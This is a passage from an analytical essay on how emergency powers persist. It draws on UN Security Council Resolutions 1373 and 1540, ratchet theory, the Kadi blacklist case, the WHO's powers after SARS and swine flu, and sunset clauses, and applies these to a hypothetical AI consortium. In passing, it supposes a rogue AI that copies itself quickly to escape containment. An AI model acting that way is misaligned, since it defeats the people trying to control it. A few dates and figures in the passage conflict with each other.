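In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. The existing treaties dealt mainly with states and barely covered private groups. The gap looked more dangerous in February 2004, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The American draft, which became Resolution 1540, required every state to ban private groups by law from acquiring such weapons, to guard the relevant materials and to control their export.

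The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, notes that governments and campaigners asked throughout the negotiations whether the Council was taking on a legislative role. Six countries outside the Council requested a public debate, which took place on 22 April 2004. The record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) shows that more than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the chair allowed each four minutes.

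Many speakers disputed the Council's right to pursue this aim by making law, though hardly anyone objected to the aim itself. India objected to the Council's growing habit of legislating for the world and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Iran and Indonesia argued that the Charter gave the Council no such authority. Cuba said that states should take on obligations only through treaties they had helped to negotiate. In the afternoon, according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt made a similar argument about the Charter, and Nepal's delegate urged the Council not to act as "a world legislature, a world administration and a world court rolled into one".

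Pakistan argued that the five permanent members had a conflict of interest in supervising everyone else, because they all had nuclear weapons and could veto any measure against themselves. It also argued that the danger was not imminent, because terrorists would find a nuclear weapon very hard to obtain. These were reasonable points, though Pakistan and India had their own reasons to make them, as both had built nuclear weapons outside the main treaty against their spread.

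Other delegates worried about the use of force, since Chapter VII also allows military action. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq a year earlier over weapons that turned out not to exist, and Cuba feared that some power would treat the new resolution as permission to attack. The sponsors replied that any enforcement would need a separate Council decision.

Several governments accepted the resolution as an exception but wanted it to be temporary, a middle position that is particularly relevant to a consortium. Algeria thought that the Charter clearly gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the Council should act anyway because no treaty covered the danger. Algeria also asked for a sunset clause for the monitoring committee. Switzerland wanted a provisional arrangement with a later review, and New Zealand called the draft a stopgap. Egypt and Nigeria wanted the resolution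 to last only until states had negotiated a treaty.

Supporters argued that the matter was urgent. Britain said that "only the Security Council can act with the necessary speed and authority", a legal version of the claim that only one body is capable of acting. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years. Spain openly described the Council as legislating for the entire international community.

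### Why the objectors lost

On 28 April all fifteen members voted in favour. The critics could not have blocked the resolution even if they had stayed united. It needed nine votes and had ten likely ones, from the seven members that sponsored the final draft and from Angola, Chile and Germany, which had spoken in favour of acting. The main doubters on the Council were Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and none of them had a veto. China had a veto, but at China's request the sponsors had already removed a reference to intercepting shipments. India, Egypt, Iran, Indonesia, Cuba and Nepal had no vote.

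The sponsors took up only part of an alternative approach that Brazil had circulated, but they revised their own draft three times. The final version applied only to future events, did not oblige states to join treaties they had rejected, and limited the committee to two years. After the vote, according to the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), Pakistan explained that these changes had allowed it to support the resolution. It added that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world", though its vote had helped to make the precedent unanimous.

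The objectors were also in an awkward position because they agreed about the danger, and a vote against the resolution would have looked like indifference to terrorists with nuclear weapons. The Philippines, which at first sounded uneasy about the method, became a sponsor and said the threat should outweigh "legal niceties". Members of a consortium might find it just as awkward to oppose an emergency power during an epidemic, even if they objected only to who would hold it.

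Some governments had asked for a temporary measure, but the Council set a time limit only on the committee, not on the duties. Germany hoped that both the committee and the resolution would have served their purpose after two years. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the Council extended the committee for another two years in 2006. The committee's present mandate runs until November 2032, and no treaty has replaced the resolution.

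In 2014 the Council used the same method in Resolution 2178, which required states to criminalize travel abroad to join terrorist groups. By then this power, which had alarmed dozens of governments in 2004, had become fairly ordinary, and Kreuder-Sonnen found hardly any criticism of the resolution outside universities. In 2017, Resolution 2396 required governments to collect airline passenger records and biometric data such as fingerprints.

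The Council has not legislated this way on every subject, however. Mexico's delegate feared in 2004 that it would do so on other new problems. It has made general laws about terrorists and the weapons they might obtain, but not about epidemics. If a consortium's powers expanded in the same way, a right to enter networks during a cyberattack might grow into a standing role in network security without giving the consortium any say over hospitals.

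### What the lawyers made of it

Some of the best-known legal studies of Resolution 1373 gave qualified support to lawmaking by the Security Council. In *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002), Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, wrote that the new tool could be valuable if the Council used it prudently. Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), accepted that the Charter allowed the Council to make general rules, provided that each one responded to a threat to peace and was proportionate to it.

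José Alvarez was more worried about who was making the law. In *Hegemonic International Law Revisited* (2003), he argued that the United States could use the Council to turn its own policies into duties for every state. This is more serious than a dispute over the Charter's wording, because a weak government can bargain over a treaty's terms or stay out, but most governments could do neither in the Council's three-minute meeting.

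Kim Lane Scheppele studied how governments applied the resolution at home, and Kreuder-Sonnen draws on her work to show that the harm was uneven. The permanent members had to change little. Weaker Western democracies tightened their security laws and weakened constitutional rights in the process. The worst effects were in smaller developing countries, where governments used the new duties against their domestic opponents.

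In 2012, for example, an Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison under a 2009 anti-terrorism law. Without an agreed definition of terrorism, governments like Ethiopia's could present repression as compliance with a UN duty, although Ethiopia's rulers had jailed critics before and needed little encouragement from the Council. The Council later tried to repair the damage by telling states in 2003 to respect human rights when fighting terrorism, and by describing in 2004 the kinds of violence it meant, but it did not make that description a binding definition.

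Defenders of the Council's approach point out that states accepted the measures. The reports to the committee and the financing treaty, which most of the world has since joined, are some evidence of this. But some of the acceptance was probably only formal, since governments had reasons to comply that had little to do with approval, such as fear of offending Washington. India complained in 2004 that the reporting had created repetitive work and burdensome bureaucracy without matching results.

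They also argue that treaties were too slow. That was true in the case of Resolution 1373, since the financing treaty had gained only four ratifications in 21 months. The attacks led governments to ratify faster, and the treaty took effect in April 2002, but at first it bound only the minority of states that had joined.

The argument is weaker for Resolution 1540. The permanent members spent about five months negotiating the draft among themselves, which suggests that some delay was acceptable. In April 2005, a year after the vote, the General Assembly adopted a treaty on nuclear terrorism. It was only a partial substitute, because it had been under negotiation since 1998, did not cover chemical or biological weapons, and took effect only in 2007. Still, the Council could have acted at once and set a date for replacing its rules with negotiated ones, as Egypt and Nigeria had more or less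 suggested.

### Authority without tools, and tools without authority

The Council of 2001 and an AI consortium would have almost opposite strengths.

| | Security Council in 2001 | Consortium in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to bind every state | Yes, under Chapter VII | None, unless somebody grants it |
| Its own means of acting | Almost none | The remedy, and perhaps the ability to enter networks |
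| Who does the work | Parliaments, banks and police | The consortium's staff and systems, alone or with governments |
| How a government can resist | Delay, or pass a weak law | Refuse the terms and risk going without the remedy |

The Council could order states to freeze bank accounts but could not freeze them itself, so national governments had to carry out every duty in Resolution 1373. This allowed the abuses that Scheppele described, but it also let national courts intervene. In January 2010 the UK Supreme Court struck down an order that British ministers had made to carry out the resolution. The ministers had frozen the assets of people they only had reasonable grounds to suspect, which went further than the Council required, and they had done so without a vote in Parliament. Parliament restored the freezes within weeks, so the suspects gained little, but ministers did have to ask elected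 representatives for the power.

In Resolution 1373, the Security Council left all the practical work to governments. A consortium that could install a fix directly on millions of computers would not need a parliament, a bank or a police force to cooperate, and nobody would have to pass a law that a court could then examine. The resolution is therefore a poor guide to how governments would react if a consortium acted alone.

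The permanent members also gave the new power to themselves, and each could veto any law it opposed. If they empowered a consortium, it would be a separate organisation, and only the members that controlled it would have similar protection. The United States would control Forethought's project and might welcome an authority leap. China and Russia would be outside the project, roughly where Pakistan was in 2004, except that they could veto Council resolutions.

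The precedent is weak evidence of how often crises lead to leaps in authority. Kreuder-Sonnen chose cases in which organisations had made such a leap, and he acknowledges that this choice cannot show when leaps happen. Many crises have passed without one, and governments gave the WHO no comparable power during Covid-19. States may have kept Resolution 1373 because they had no strong wish to get rid of it, so its age does not show that they were unable to.

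### If the Council lent its authority

The Council could combine the two kinds of power by passing a resolution authorising the consortium to act on its behalf. It has delegated authority before. In 1990 it authorised a coalition of states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In 1999, after NATO's war with Yugoslavia, it set up a UN mission to administer Kosovo. In its first regulation, the mission claimed all legislative and executive authority there, including the administration of the courts, and UN police and NATO-led troops supported it. An international organisation can therefore govern people lawfully. But Kosovo was a single territory of about two million people, and Yugoslavia had agreed, under military pressure, to let the UN in.

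A resolution might order every state to admit the consortium's staff and follow their instructions until a virus or a rogue AI was under control. Governments had been entitled to turn the consortium away if they thought the bargain was bad. Under the resolution, a government that did so would be breaking international law, and it would still need the remedy. The consortium would gain the legal authority it lacked, and the Council's orders would no longer depend on dozens of reluctant parliaments.

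Delegation would bring some supervision too. The Council could limit the consortium to named tasks, demand regular reports and set an end date, none of which it could impose on a body that had started acting on its own. In a 2007 case about Kosovo, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the powers it had delegated, although the Council had little to do with daily operations. Such distant control would be even weaker over a consortium if its own models were the only ones able to interpret the evidence in its reports.

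A more cautious resolution could keep the structure of 1373. The consortium would identify the dangerous machines or design the vaccine, the Council would oblige states to act on its findings, and national officials would do the work under their own laws and courts. This would suit most software repairs and epidemics, though it might delay the response to an epidemic by a few days. It would be too slow against a rogue AI that copies itself quickly, unless governments had already given their network operators standing orders to disconnect the machines involved.

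## The ratchet: why temporary powers persist, and when they do not

The argument's fourth premise is that the consortium's new powers would outlast the catastrophe. Resolution 1373 outlived its emergency, but other emergency powers end on time, as the Roman dictators' powers did for centuries. How likely the premise is to be true depends on how often such powers persist and on what leads governments to withdraw them.

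### What counts as a ratchet

A ratchet is a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Social scientists use the word for a pattern in which a government or organisation gains authority during a crisis and afterwards keeps more than it would have had if the pre-crisis trend had continued.

Comparison with the pre-crisis trend makes the idea testable. Suppose a health ministry had 100 inspectors before an epidemic and was adding five a year. It hires 200 more for the epidemic and later lets most of them go. If it has 120 inspectors four years after the outbreak began, nothing has ratcheted, because it would have had 120 without the epidemic. If it has 180, the extra 60 are the ratchet.

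Growth in government is not enough to show a ratchet. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025), which introduces a group of papers from the libertarian Independent Institute, gives figures on the size of American government. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, but the population more than doubled, so there are now fewer federal workers per head. State government employment did grow faster than the population, from 1.1 million in 1955 to 5.4 million, but that does not show that crises caused the growth.

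Even a partial ratchet can add up. Suppose a body starts with 1 unit of authority, gains 3 units in each crisis and keeps a quarter of each gain.

| Crisis | Authority before | At the peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 4 |

The body gives back three-quarters of its new powers after each crisis, as its defenders can truthfully say. But after the fourth crisis, its everyday authority is 4 units, as much as it had at the height of the first emergency.

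The result also depends on what governments do between crises. If they removed half of the leftover powers before each new crisis, the body would never enter a crisis with more than 1.75 units of authority. Authority could also rise from 1 to 4 units without a ratchet if it was already growing by 0.75 units per period for other reasons. Anyone testing for a ratchet has to distinguish between these histories.

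### British taxes and American crises

Two British economists, Peacock and Wiseman, described an early version of the idea in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They found that government spending rose in jumps, from 9% of national output in 1890 to 37% in 1955. Spending peaked during wars or preparations for war. After each world war it fell, but only to a plateau higher than the previous one.

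Peacock and Wiseman explained the jumps by what taxpayers would tolerate. In settled times, people have fairly fixed ideas about how much tax is reasonable, which keeps the government from spending as much as many of them would like. In a war, they accept taxes they would once have refused. When the war ends, they are used to paying, and the government can spend the money on something else. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

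They also described an "inspection effect", in which a war draws attention to problems that people had overlooked. German bombing forced the British government to replace the work of voluntary hospitals, which helped bring about the National Health Service. This kind of growth does not require anyone to cling to power. A consortium might similarly find old flaws in hospital software during a cyberattack.

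Peacock and Wiseman tested their explanation against other causes and found that population growth, inflation and unemployment could not account for the pattern. They then subtracted war pensions, interest on war debt and even peacetime defence from the totals, and the peaks and plateaus remained. But they did not claim that upheavals inevitably raise spending for good.

The economist Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), developed the idea into a general account of how the American federal government grew in the twentieth century. He divided each episode into five stages: normal life, expansion, a period at full strength, retrenchment, and a new normal in which government is larger than it would have been without the crisis. He was interested in the range of things government does as well as its size. In 1943, for example, Congress helped pay for the war by making employers deduct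 income tax from wages, which they still do.

For a consortium, the scope of its powers matters more than its size. An organisation that kept a right to enter private networks might spend no more than before, so the ratchet would not appear in its budget.

### Why a power might outlast its emergency

The simplest explanation is that some people gain from a power and defend it. Kreuder-Sonnen expects an international organisation's strongest members to favour keeping its emergency powers, since it could hardly have gained them without their consent. Private companies can benefit too. Operation Warp Speed, an American programme, brought six vaccine developers and seven government agencies together during Covid-19. Hall and Yonk summarise a paper that argues these partnerships survived the emergency, since the government went on paying for vaccines as public demand fell. But they did not all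 survive for long. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on vaccines that used the same mRNA technology as two of the main Covid-19 vaccines.

Precedent is a separate mechanism that can work even when nobody is lobbying. Once a body has used a power without serious opposition, its lawyers can cite that use to justify the next one. Kreuder-Sonnen thinks international law is especially open to this because few international courts can hear a challenge, and a breach that enough states tolerate can become the accepted reading of the rule.

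Habituation affects both the officials who use a power and the people subject to it. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes the lawyers Oren Gross and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, who argue that officials get used to working with fewer restraints and then resist their return. Heupel and colleagues describe how the UN Security Council's committee on Resolution 1540, which aims to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups, made an unusual power look ordinary. The committee worked with established non-proliferation bodies and asked governments for reports like those they already sent to UN human rights bodies. It also did not punish governments that failed to comply, and it involved academics who might have criticised it in its reviews. A consortium could make its own powers look ordinary in much the same way by sending hospitals a familiar-looking security questionnaire every year.

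An emergency power can outlast the emergency because someone has already paid for its staff and equipment. Suppose a system for monitoring hospital networks costs 100 units to build and 5 a year to run, and is worth 8 a year to the government. Over ten years it would cost 150 and bring benefits of 80, so the government would not build it in normal times. But if the system was already built during an emergency, running it for ten more years costs only 50 and still brings benefits of 80, so it makes sense to keep it.

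A crisis also has lasting effects through the people who served in it. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes a biography of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. According to the biography, wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans a taste for power, and they took their new contacts and beliefs back to their law offices and classrooms. Many who had worked with Stimson later shaped Cold War policy. An AI consortium's emergency staff might similarly move into national ministries and still see the consortium's role as natural.

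The remaining mechanism is redefining the emergency as a continuing threat. Powers granted after an attack may be kept because terrorism continues, and powers granted during an outbreak may be kept because somebody could engineer another virus. The consortium would be well placed to make this argument persuasive, because its models might supply most of the evidence about future threats. Parliaments and courts often defer to officials who hold secret intelligence, and they might defer even more readily to a system whose analysis nobody else could reproduce.

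A new enemy can also replace an old one as the reason for keeping emergency powers. Hall and Yonk describe a paper on "compounded" crises, in which the United States built nuclear weapons for fear of Nazi Germany and then expanded its arsenal for fear of the Soviet Union. Another paper in the group applies the ratchet to relations between the United States and China since the 1970s. When either government expands its powers, the other treats this as a crisis and expands its own, which leaves both with less opportunity to cut back. If China stayed outside the consortium, the consortium's new inspection powers might lead Beijing to speed up its own AI programme. The consortium's defenders would then have a new reason to keep those powers.

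### What the statistics show

Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, tested the theory on American federal spending since 1800. The raw figures seem to show four ratchets, one each for the Civil War, the two world wars and the Great Depression. Holcombe then allowed for war-related spending and for serial correlation. Serial correlation is the tendency of each year's figure to resemble the last, and it can make one jump look like many separate pieces of evidence.

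After these corrections, only the ratchets of the First World War and the Depression were clear. Both occurred near the time, early in the twentieth century, when federal spending began a lasting shift to much faster growth than in the nineteenth. Holcombe concluded that the interesting question was why the trend had changed. The result fits poorly with a theory that treats crises as the main cause, especially because the Second World War, the largest crisis, left no clear ratchet.

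Higgs complained in his Independent Institute essay that economists had mistaken his theory for one about spending alone. Power, institutions and beliefs are hard to quantify, and he thought historians were better placed to trace them. He has a point, and it applies strongly to a consortium. But including them makes the theory harder to refute, since someone who finds no ratchet in the budget can always look for one in people's attitudes.

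*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. Both figures are relative increases. If 4% of democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, a 59% increase makes it about 6.4%, so most emergencies would still end with democracy intact.

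The comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect, because a leader who already wants to weaken parliament has a motive to declare an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney compare a state of emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness as well as something that makes it worse. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on one kind of emergency, gives formal emergency powers a smaller role. It tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state's security apparatus and by corroding politics. That conclusion fits the mechanism of staff and equipment better than the mechanism of precedent.

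The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have found that nine in ten modern constitutions have emergency provisions. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, a study from this line of research, identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. These are not necessarily cases of temporary powers persisting, because a government can also break the law by declaring an emergency improperly or by exceeding its powers during one.

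Broad emergency powers do not seem to make governments better at handling disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that more people died in natural disasters of a given severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. Countries with permissive constitutions may differ in other ways that increase deaths, but the finding is still evidence against the assumption that a consortium would save more people if its founders gave it broader powers.

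*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies. Permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk. Surprisingly, so did a stronger rule of law, perhaps because governments in such countries had more rules to break. A consortium run by law-abiding democracies might therefore still exceed its mandate in an epidemic.

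The pandemic is also a large example of emergency powers ending. At least 125 national governments declared a state of emergency over Covid-19, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. By the summer of 2023 most had ended it, and the lockdowns and travel bans were gone too. But governments seem to stop using emergency powers much more readily than they give up the right to use them again. Constitutional Change's *New article on Emergency Powers* describes a study of constitutions since 1950, which found that countries with emergency provisions are very unlikely to remove them.

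Weak oversight may make ratchets stronger. *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances* examined 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002 and found that officials changed their budgets by different amounts after overspending than after underspending. The difference was larger in districts that faced less competition and where voters had less influence. School budgets are very different from emergency powers, but a consortium would have no competitors or voters.

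### Posner and Vermeule's objection

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), and at greater length in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), that the ratchet lacks a convincing mechanism. Such a mechanism would have to let powers grow but stop them from shrinking, and the usual candidates seem to work in both directions. Inertia makes an old power hard to repeal, but it should also make a new one hard to introduce. Interest groups that gain from a power will defend it, but groups that lose from it will attack it.

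They also doubt that people would be so short-sighted. If citizens knew that emergency powers always became permanent, they would refuse to grant them or insist on limits. History seems to support this doubt. The United States has been through a civil war, two world wars and the Cold War, and Americans have much broader civil liberties than in 1800. If a power does last, it may be because it works, and the balance between security and liberty before the crisis may have been wrong.

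A good answer to the claim about inertia draws on Kreuder-Sonnen's point about voting rules. A crisis removes the obstacles to creating a new power, but they return when governments try to repeal it. Suppose nine of the consortium's twelve governments must agree to change its powers. During the epidemic, all twelve vote to let it give orders to factories. Two years later, eight want to repeal that power and four want to keep it. It stays because repeal is one vote short. Sunk costs also favor keeping the hospital monitoring system, since switching it off would not recover the money spent to build it.

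People can foresee that temporary powers will become permanent and still accept them. A government facing millions of deaths may reasonably agree to a permanent loss of authority if it has no better option. The burden may also fall on those who did not consent. Americans who dislike an emergency law can vote against the legislators who passed it, but most of the governments bound by Resolution 1373 had no vote on it.

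The history of American liberties is harder to interpret. Liberties may have grown for other reasons, such as the civil rights movement, while each emergency left them narrower than they would otherwise have been. That would meet the definition of a ratchet. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the emergencies, so a believer in ratchets can explain away almost any increase in freedom.

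Posner and Vermeule's objection therefore refutes the claim that emergency powers always persist, but few careful writers make that claim. Kreuder-Sonnen himself calls the ratchet a tendency and "not an institutional automatism". The objection is much weaker against the narrower claim that a power is likely to last when ending it takes more agreement than its opponents can gather.

### When international organisations keep their powers

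Kreuder-Sonnen has also tried to explain why some international organisations keep their emergency powers and others do not. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers* (E-International Relations), he summarises the theory from his 2019 book. After a crisis, the states and officials who gained from the new powers try to make them permanent, and those who lost try to remove or limit them. Each side needs to convince the governments, courts and publics whose acceptance the organisation depends on, and the side with the more credible case about proportionality wins.

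An emergency measure is proportionate if its benefits justify its costs, and Kreuder-Sonnen breaks the question into three parts:

- **Necessity.** Supporters are more credible if people still see the crisis as severe and lasting.
- **Functionality.** They are also more credible if the measures clearly worked.
- **Intrusiveness.** Opponents are more credible if the measures interfered with widely recognised rights, especially those of individuals.

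Kreuder-Sonnen calls this a proportionality theory. It concerns whether people can be persuaded that a measure is proportionate, so a measure that is in fact disproportionate could still survive. The theory would be circular if the only evidence that an argument was credible were its success. He avoids this by tying credibility to outside conditions, such as how worried the public was at the time.

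He tested it on six cases, including the European Central Bank's role in the euro crisis. Four of the cases form two pairs, and in each pair a single organisation kept one power and accepted limits on another.

| Power | Sense of crisis during the dispute | Did it seem to work? | Who bore the cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council lawmaking | High | Hard to tell | States | Became normal |
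| Security Council blacklists | Fading | Disputed | Named individuals | New safeguards |
| WHO powers after SARS | High | Yes | A few governments | Written into the rules |
| WHO powers after swine flu | Low | Doubtful | Governments that bought vaccine | Reviews and more openness |

### The blacklists and the Kadi case

The Security Council's lawmaking mostly placed burdens on states, and in 2004 the fear of nuclear terrorism was still strong, so arguments about the Council's legal authority persuaded few people outside the governments that already opposed the lawmaking. The blacklists came from the same Council and responded to the same terrorist threat, but they affected individuals directly.

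The UN Security Council began listing people and groups linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda in 1999 and greatly expanded the system after September 2001. States had to freeze the assets of anyone on the list and stop them from travelling. A listed person had no hearing, usually could not see the evidence and had no court to appeal to. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared one listed man's situation to that of the accused in Kafka's *The Trial*.

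The UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets there. He denied any link to terrorism and sued. The EU's Court of Justice had no authority over the Security Council, but it could review the EU regulation that put the Council's decision into effect. In September 2008 the court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had denied him a fair chance to defend himself and had restricted his property rights without justification.

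The UN Charter required EU governments to freeze Kadi's assets, but the EU's highest court would not let them do it in this way. They could resolve the conflict only by persuading the UN Security Council to change its procedure, so the court gained influence over that procedure even though it had no authority over the Council.

The Council conceded in stages. In 2006 it created an office to receive requests for removal, and in 2009 it created the post of an independent Ombudsperson to examine them. From 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommended removing a name, it came off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agreed to keep it or one of them referred the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after eleven years on the list.

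Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation is that by then the public was less afraid of terrorism, while the harm to individuals was obvious and easy to describe. The most powerful states, including the United States, wanted to keep both powers, so their influence alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

"Rollback" overstates what happened to the blacklists, however. The Council accepted better procedures for freezing a person's assets, but it can still freeze them anywhere in the world, which it could not do in practice before the 1990s. Its authority grew and then came under partial control. Similarly, a consortium might have to give reasons and hear appeals but still be able to enter private networks.

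### The WHO after SARS and after swine flu

SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774, almost one in ten. The WHO issued disputed travel warnings and criticised governments in public. By the summer of 2003 the outbreak was over.

At that point the WHO's members had been discussing new health rules since the mid-1990s without much progress. They could not agree on which diseases should count as emergencies or on what the WHO should be able to recommend. SARS gave the organisation's staff a successful example to point to. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, the staff published a series of documents that presented SARS as the model of a new kind of threat. In 2005 the members wrote much of what the WHO had done into the rules, some of them grudgingly.

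All of Kreuder-Sonnen's conditions favored the WHO keeping its emergency powers. The disease was frightening, and the response seemed to have worked. The costs had fallen mainly on a few places, such as China and Canada, while every other country gained. The WHO had also imposed nothing directly on individuals.

After swine flu, the conditions were much less favourable. The virus was mild, governments had bought vaccine they did not need, and the WHO had kept its advisers' names secret. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, held a public inquiry and sharply criticised the WHO's decision-making. The WHO's own review committee then heard outside critics in public. It criticised the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest, and recommended more open procedures, which the WHO's member states endorsed.

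These reforms were real but modest. The Director-General could still declare an emergency and has done so several times since. The WHO pair is a weaker test of the theory than the Security Council pair. The governments that paid for unwanted vaccine were mostly rich European ones, which have a lot of influence in the WHO, so that influence might explain the backlash just as well as the mildness of the virus does.

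### The conditions applied to the invented virus

Suppose that, in the invented case of the engineered virus, the twelve governments let the consortium, for six months, give orders to vaccine factories and demand hospital records. The vaccine works, the epidemic ends, and the governments meet to decide what happens to the powers.

The consortium's supporters could make a strong case that its powers are still needed. This virus is gone, but the people who made it, or others with the same skills, could make another. Supporters could also show a graph of infections falling soon after the first vaccinations. Critics might reply that school closures caused much of the decline, but the best analysis of that question would probably come from the consortium's own models.

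The result could then depend on how intrusive the powers had been. Orders to factories mainly affect companies, which governments can compensate. Hospital records concern individuals, but if only an AI system reads them, most patients may never notice. Kadi knew he was on a list because his money was frozen. A patient whose records a model had misread might not know there was anything to complain about, and without someone like Kadi, the opponents would have to argue from principle without being able to identify a victim.

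If the consortium's response were successful and unintrusive, its temporary powers would therefore probably persist, much as happened after SARS. It would be more likely to lose them if it blundered or confined people to their homes by its own order. This is partly reassuring, because harmful powers attract more resistance. But governments would be judging the first use of the powers, and the consortium would keep them for later uses, perhaps under worse directors and in less suitable emergencies.

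Success could also weaken the case for keeping the powers. If the consortium stopped the virus early, many people might conclude that it had never been very dangerous, as they did with swine flu. The number of cases may matter less than how deadly the disease seems. Governments changed the rules because of SARS, which infected only about 8,000 people, whereas swine flu infected many millions and made them more suspicious of the WHO. An engineered virus that killed one patient in ten would probably frighten people enough to support keeping the powers, even if the consortium stopped it at a few thousand infections.

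A lasting power would not necessarily be illegitimate. The WHO's members negotiated the 2005 rules for two years after SARS, and the WHO's recommendations did not bind them. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that proportionality can justify a measure only while it is exceptional, and that permanent authority also needs some form of democratic approval. By that standard, the twelve governments would have to decide separately at their meeting whether the consortium had used its powers well and whether any such body should have them in ordinary times. If they decided that the consortium had used its powers well, they would be tempted to skip the second question.

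## Sunset provisions and whether they hold

A sunset provision ends a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Legislators often add one to an emergency law to keep temporary powers from becoming permanent. With the provision in place, the power lapses rather than continues if governments do nothing or cannot agree.

In the earlier example, eight of the twelve governments wanted to repeal the consortium's power over factories, but repeal needed nine votes, so the power stayed. If the power had instead expired after two years unless nine governments voted to renew it, the same four supporters could not have kept it. The sunset raises the number of governments needed to keep the power from four to nine.

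### Types of sunset provision

| Rule | If nobody acts, the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit, no renewal | Ends | The Roman dictator's six months |
| Renewal by an ordinary vote | Ends | Many counter-terrorism laws |
| Renewal by one official | Ends | American national emergencies, which the president can extend each year |
| Renewal by a rising majority | Ends | Bruce Ackerman's proposal |
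| Review without expiry | Continues | Six-monthly reviews of those emergencies by Congress |

A fixed limit is the strictest rule, but the danger may outlast it. Poland's president can declare a state of emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house of parliament can extend it once, by up to 60 days. If a deadly virus were still spreading on day 151, officials would have to give up powers they needed or break the law.

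A review that leaves the power in place is much weaker than a sunset clause, because the power's supporters can keep it by doing nothing. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each house of the US Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency. Congress mostly ignored this duty, and neither house held such a vote until 2019.

Requiring a simple majority for renewal is a weak check, since the majority that created a power can usually renew it. In Forethought's plan, the United States could renew any power alone. If renewal required two-thirds of the votes, all nine founders together would only just meet the threshold, with 67%.

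The American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that emergency powers used after a terrorist attack should become harder to renew each time. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would last two months each. The first would need 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and all later ones 80%. Opposition members would hold most seats on the oversight committees, so that legislators would not have to rely on the executive for information.

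In a consortium of twelve governments, successive extensions would need seven votes, then eight, nine and ten. If only nine governments wanted to keep a power, it would last a little over six months. Ackerman expected that legislators would still reach 80% if devastating attacks continued. That is plausible for a national parliament, but a virus might not reach three of the twelve governments, and those three could end the response for everyone or demand major concessions in return for their votes.

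### The reverse veto

The international lawyer David Caron described a version of this problem at the UN Security Council in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Once the Council has adopted a measure without an end date, any of the five permanent members can keep it in force by vetoing a resolution to end it, which Caron called the reverse veto. The 1990 trade ban on Iraq, for example, had no end date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to relax or lift it, but the United States and Britain could block them.

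An end date favors those who want a measure to end, because renewal needs a new resolution and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto it. Suppose each of the five permanent members independently has a 20% chance of wanting to end a power and always uses its veto to get its way, while the other ten members vote for renewal. The power then has about a 67% chance of ending on its end date.

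| Rule | The power survives if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The Council must vote to end it | At least one of the five wants to keep it | 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97% |
| The Council must vote to renew it | All five want to keep it | 0.8⁵, or 33% |

Permanent members do not really decide independently, and they often abstain or trade votes. The gap would therefore be smaller in practice, but still large enough to make the default rule one of the most important lines in any grant of power to the consortium.

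Opinio Juris' *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question of Termination* (2014) found that the Council tended to set limits of 12 to 18 months on sanctions meant to manage a conflict, whereas sanctions against terrorism or the spread of weapons were more likely to be indefinite. A rogue AI would probably resemble a weapons problem more than a civil war, so if the Council followed this pattern, it would be more likely to adopt a measure with no end date.

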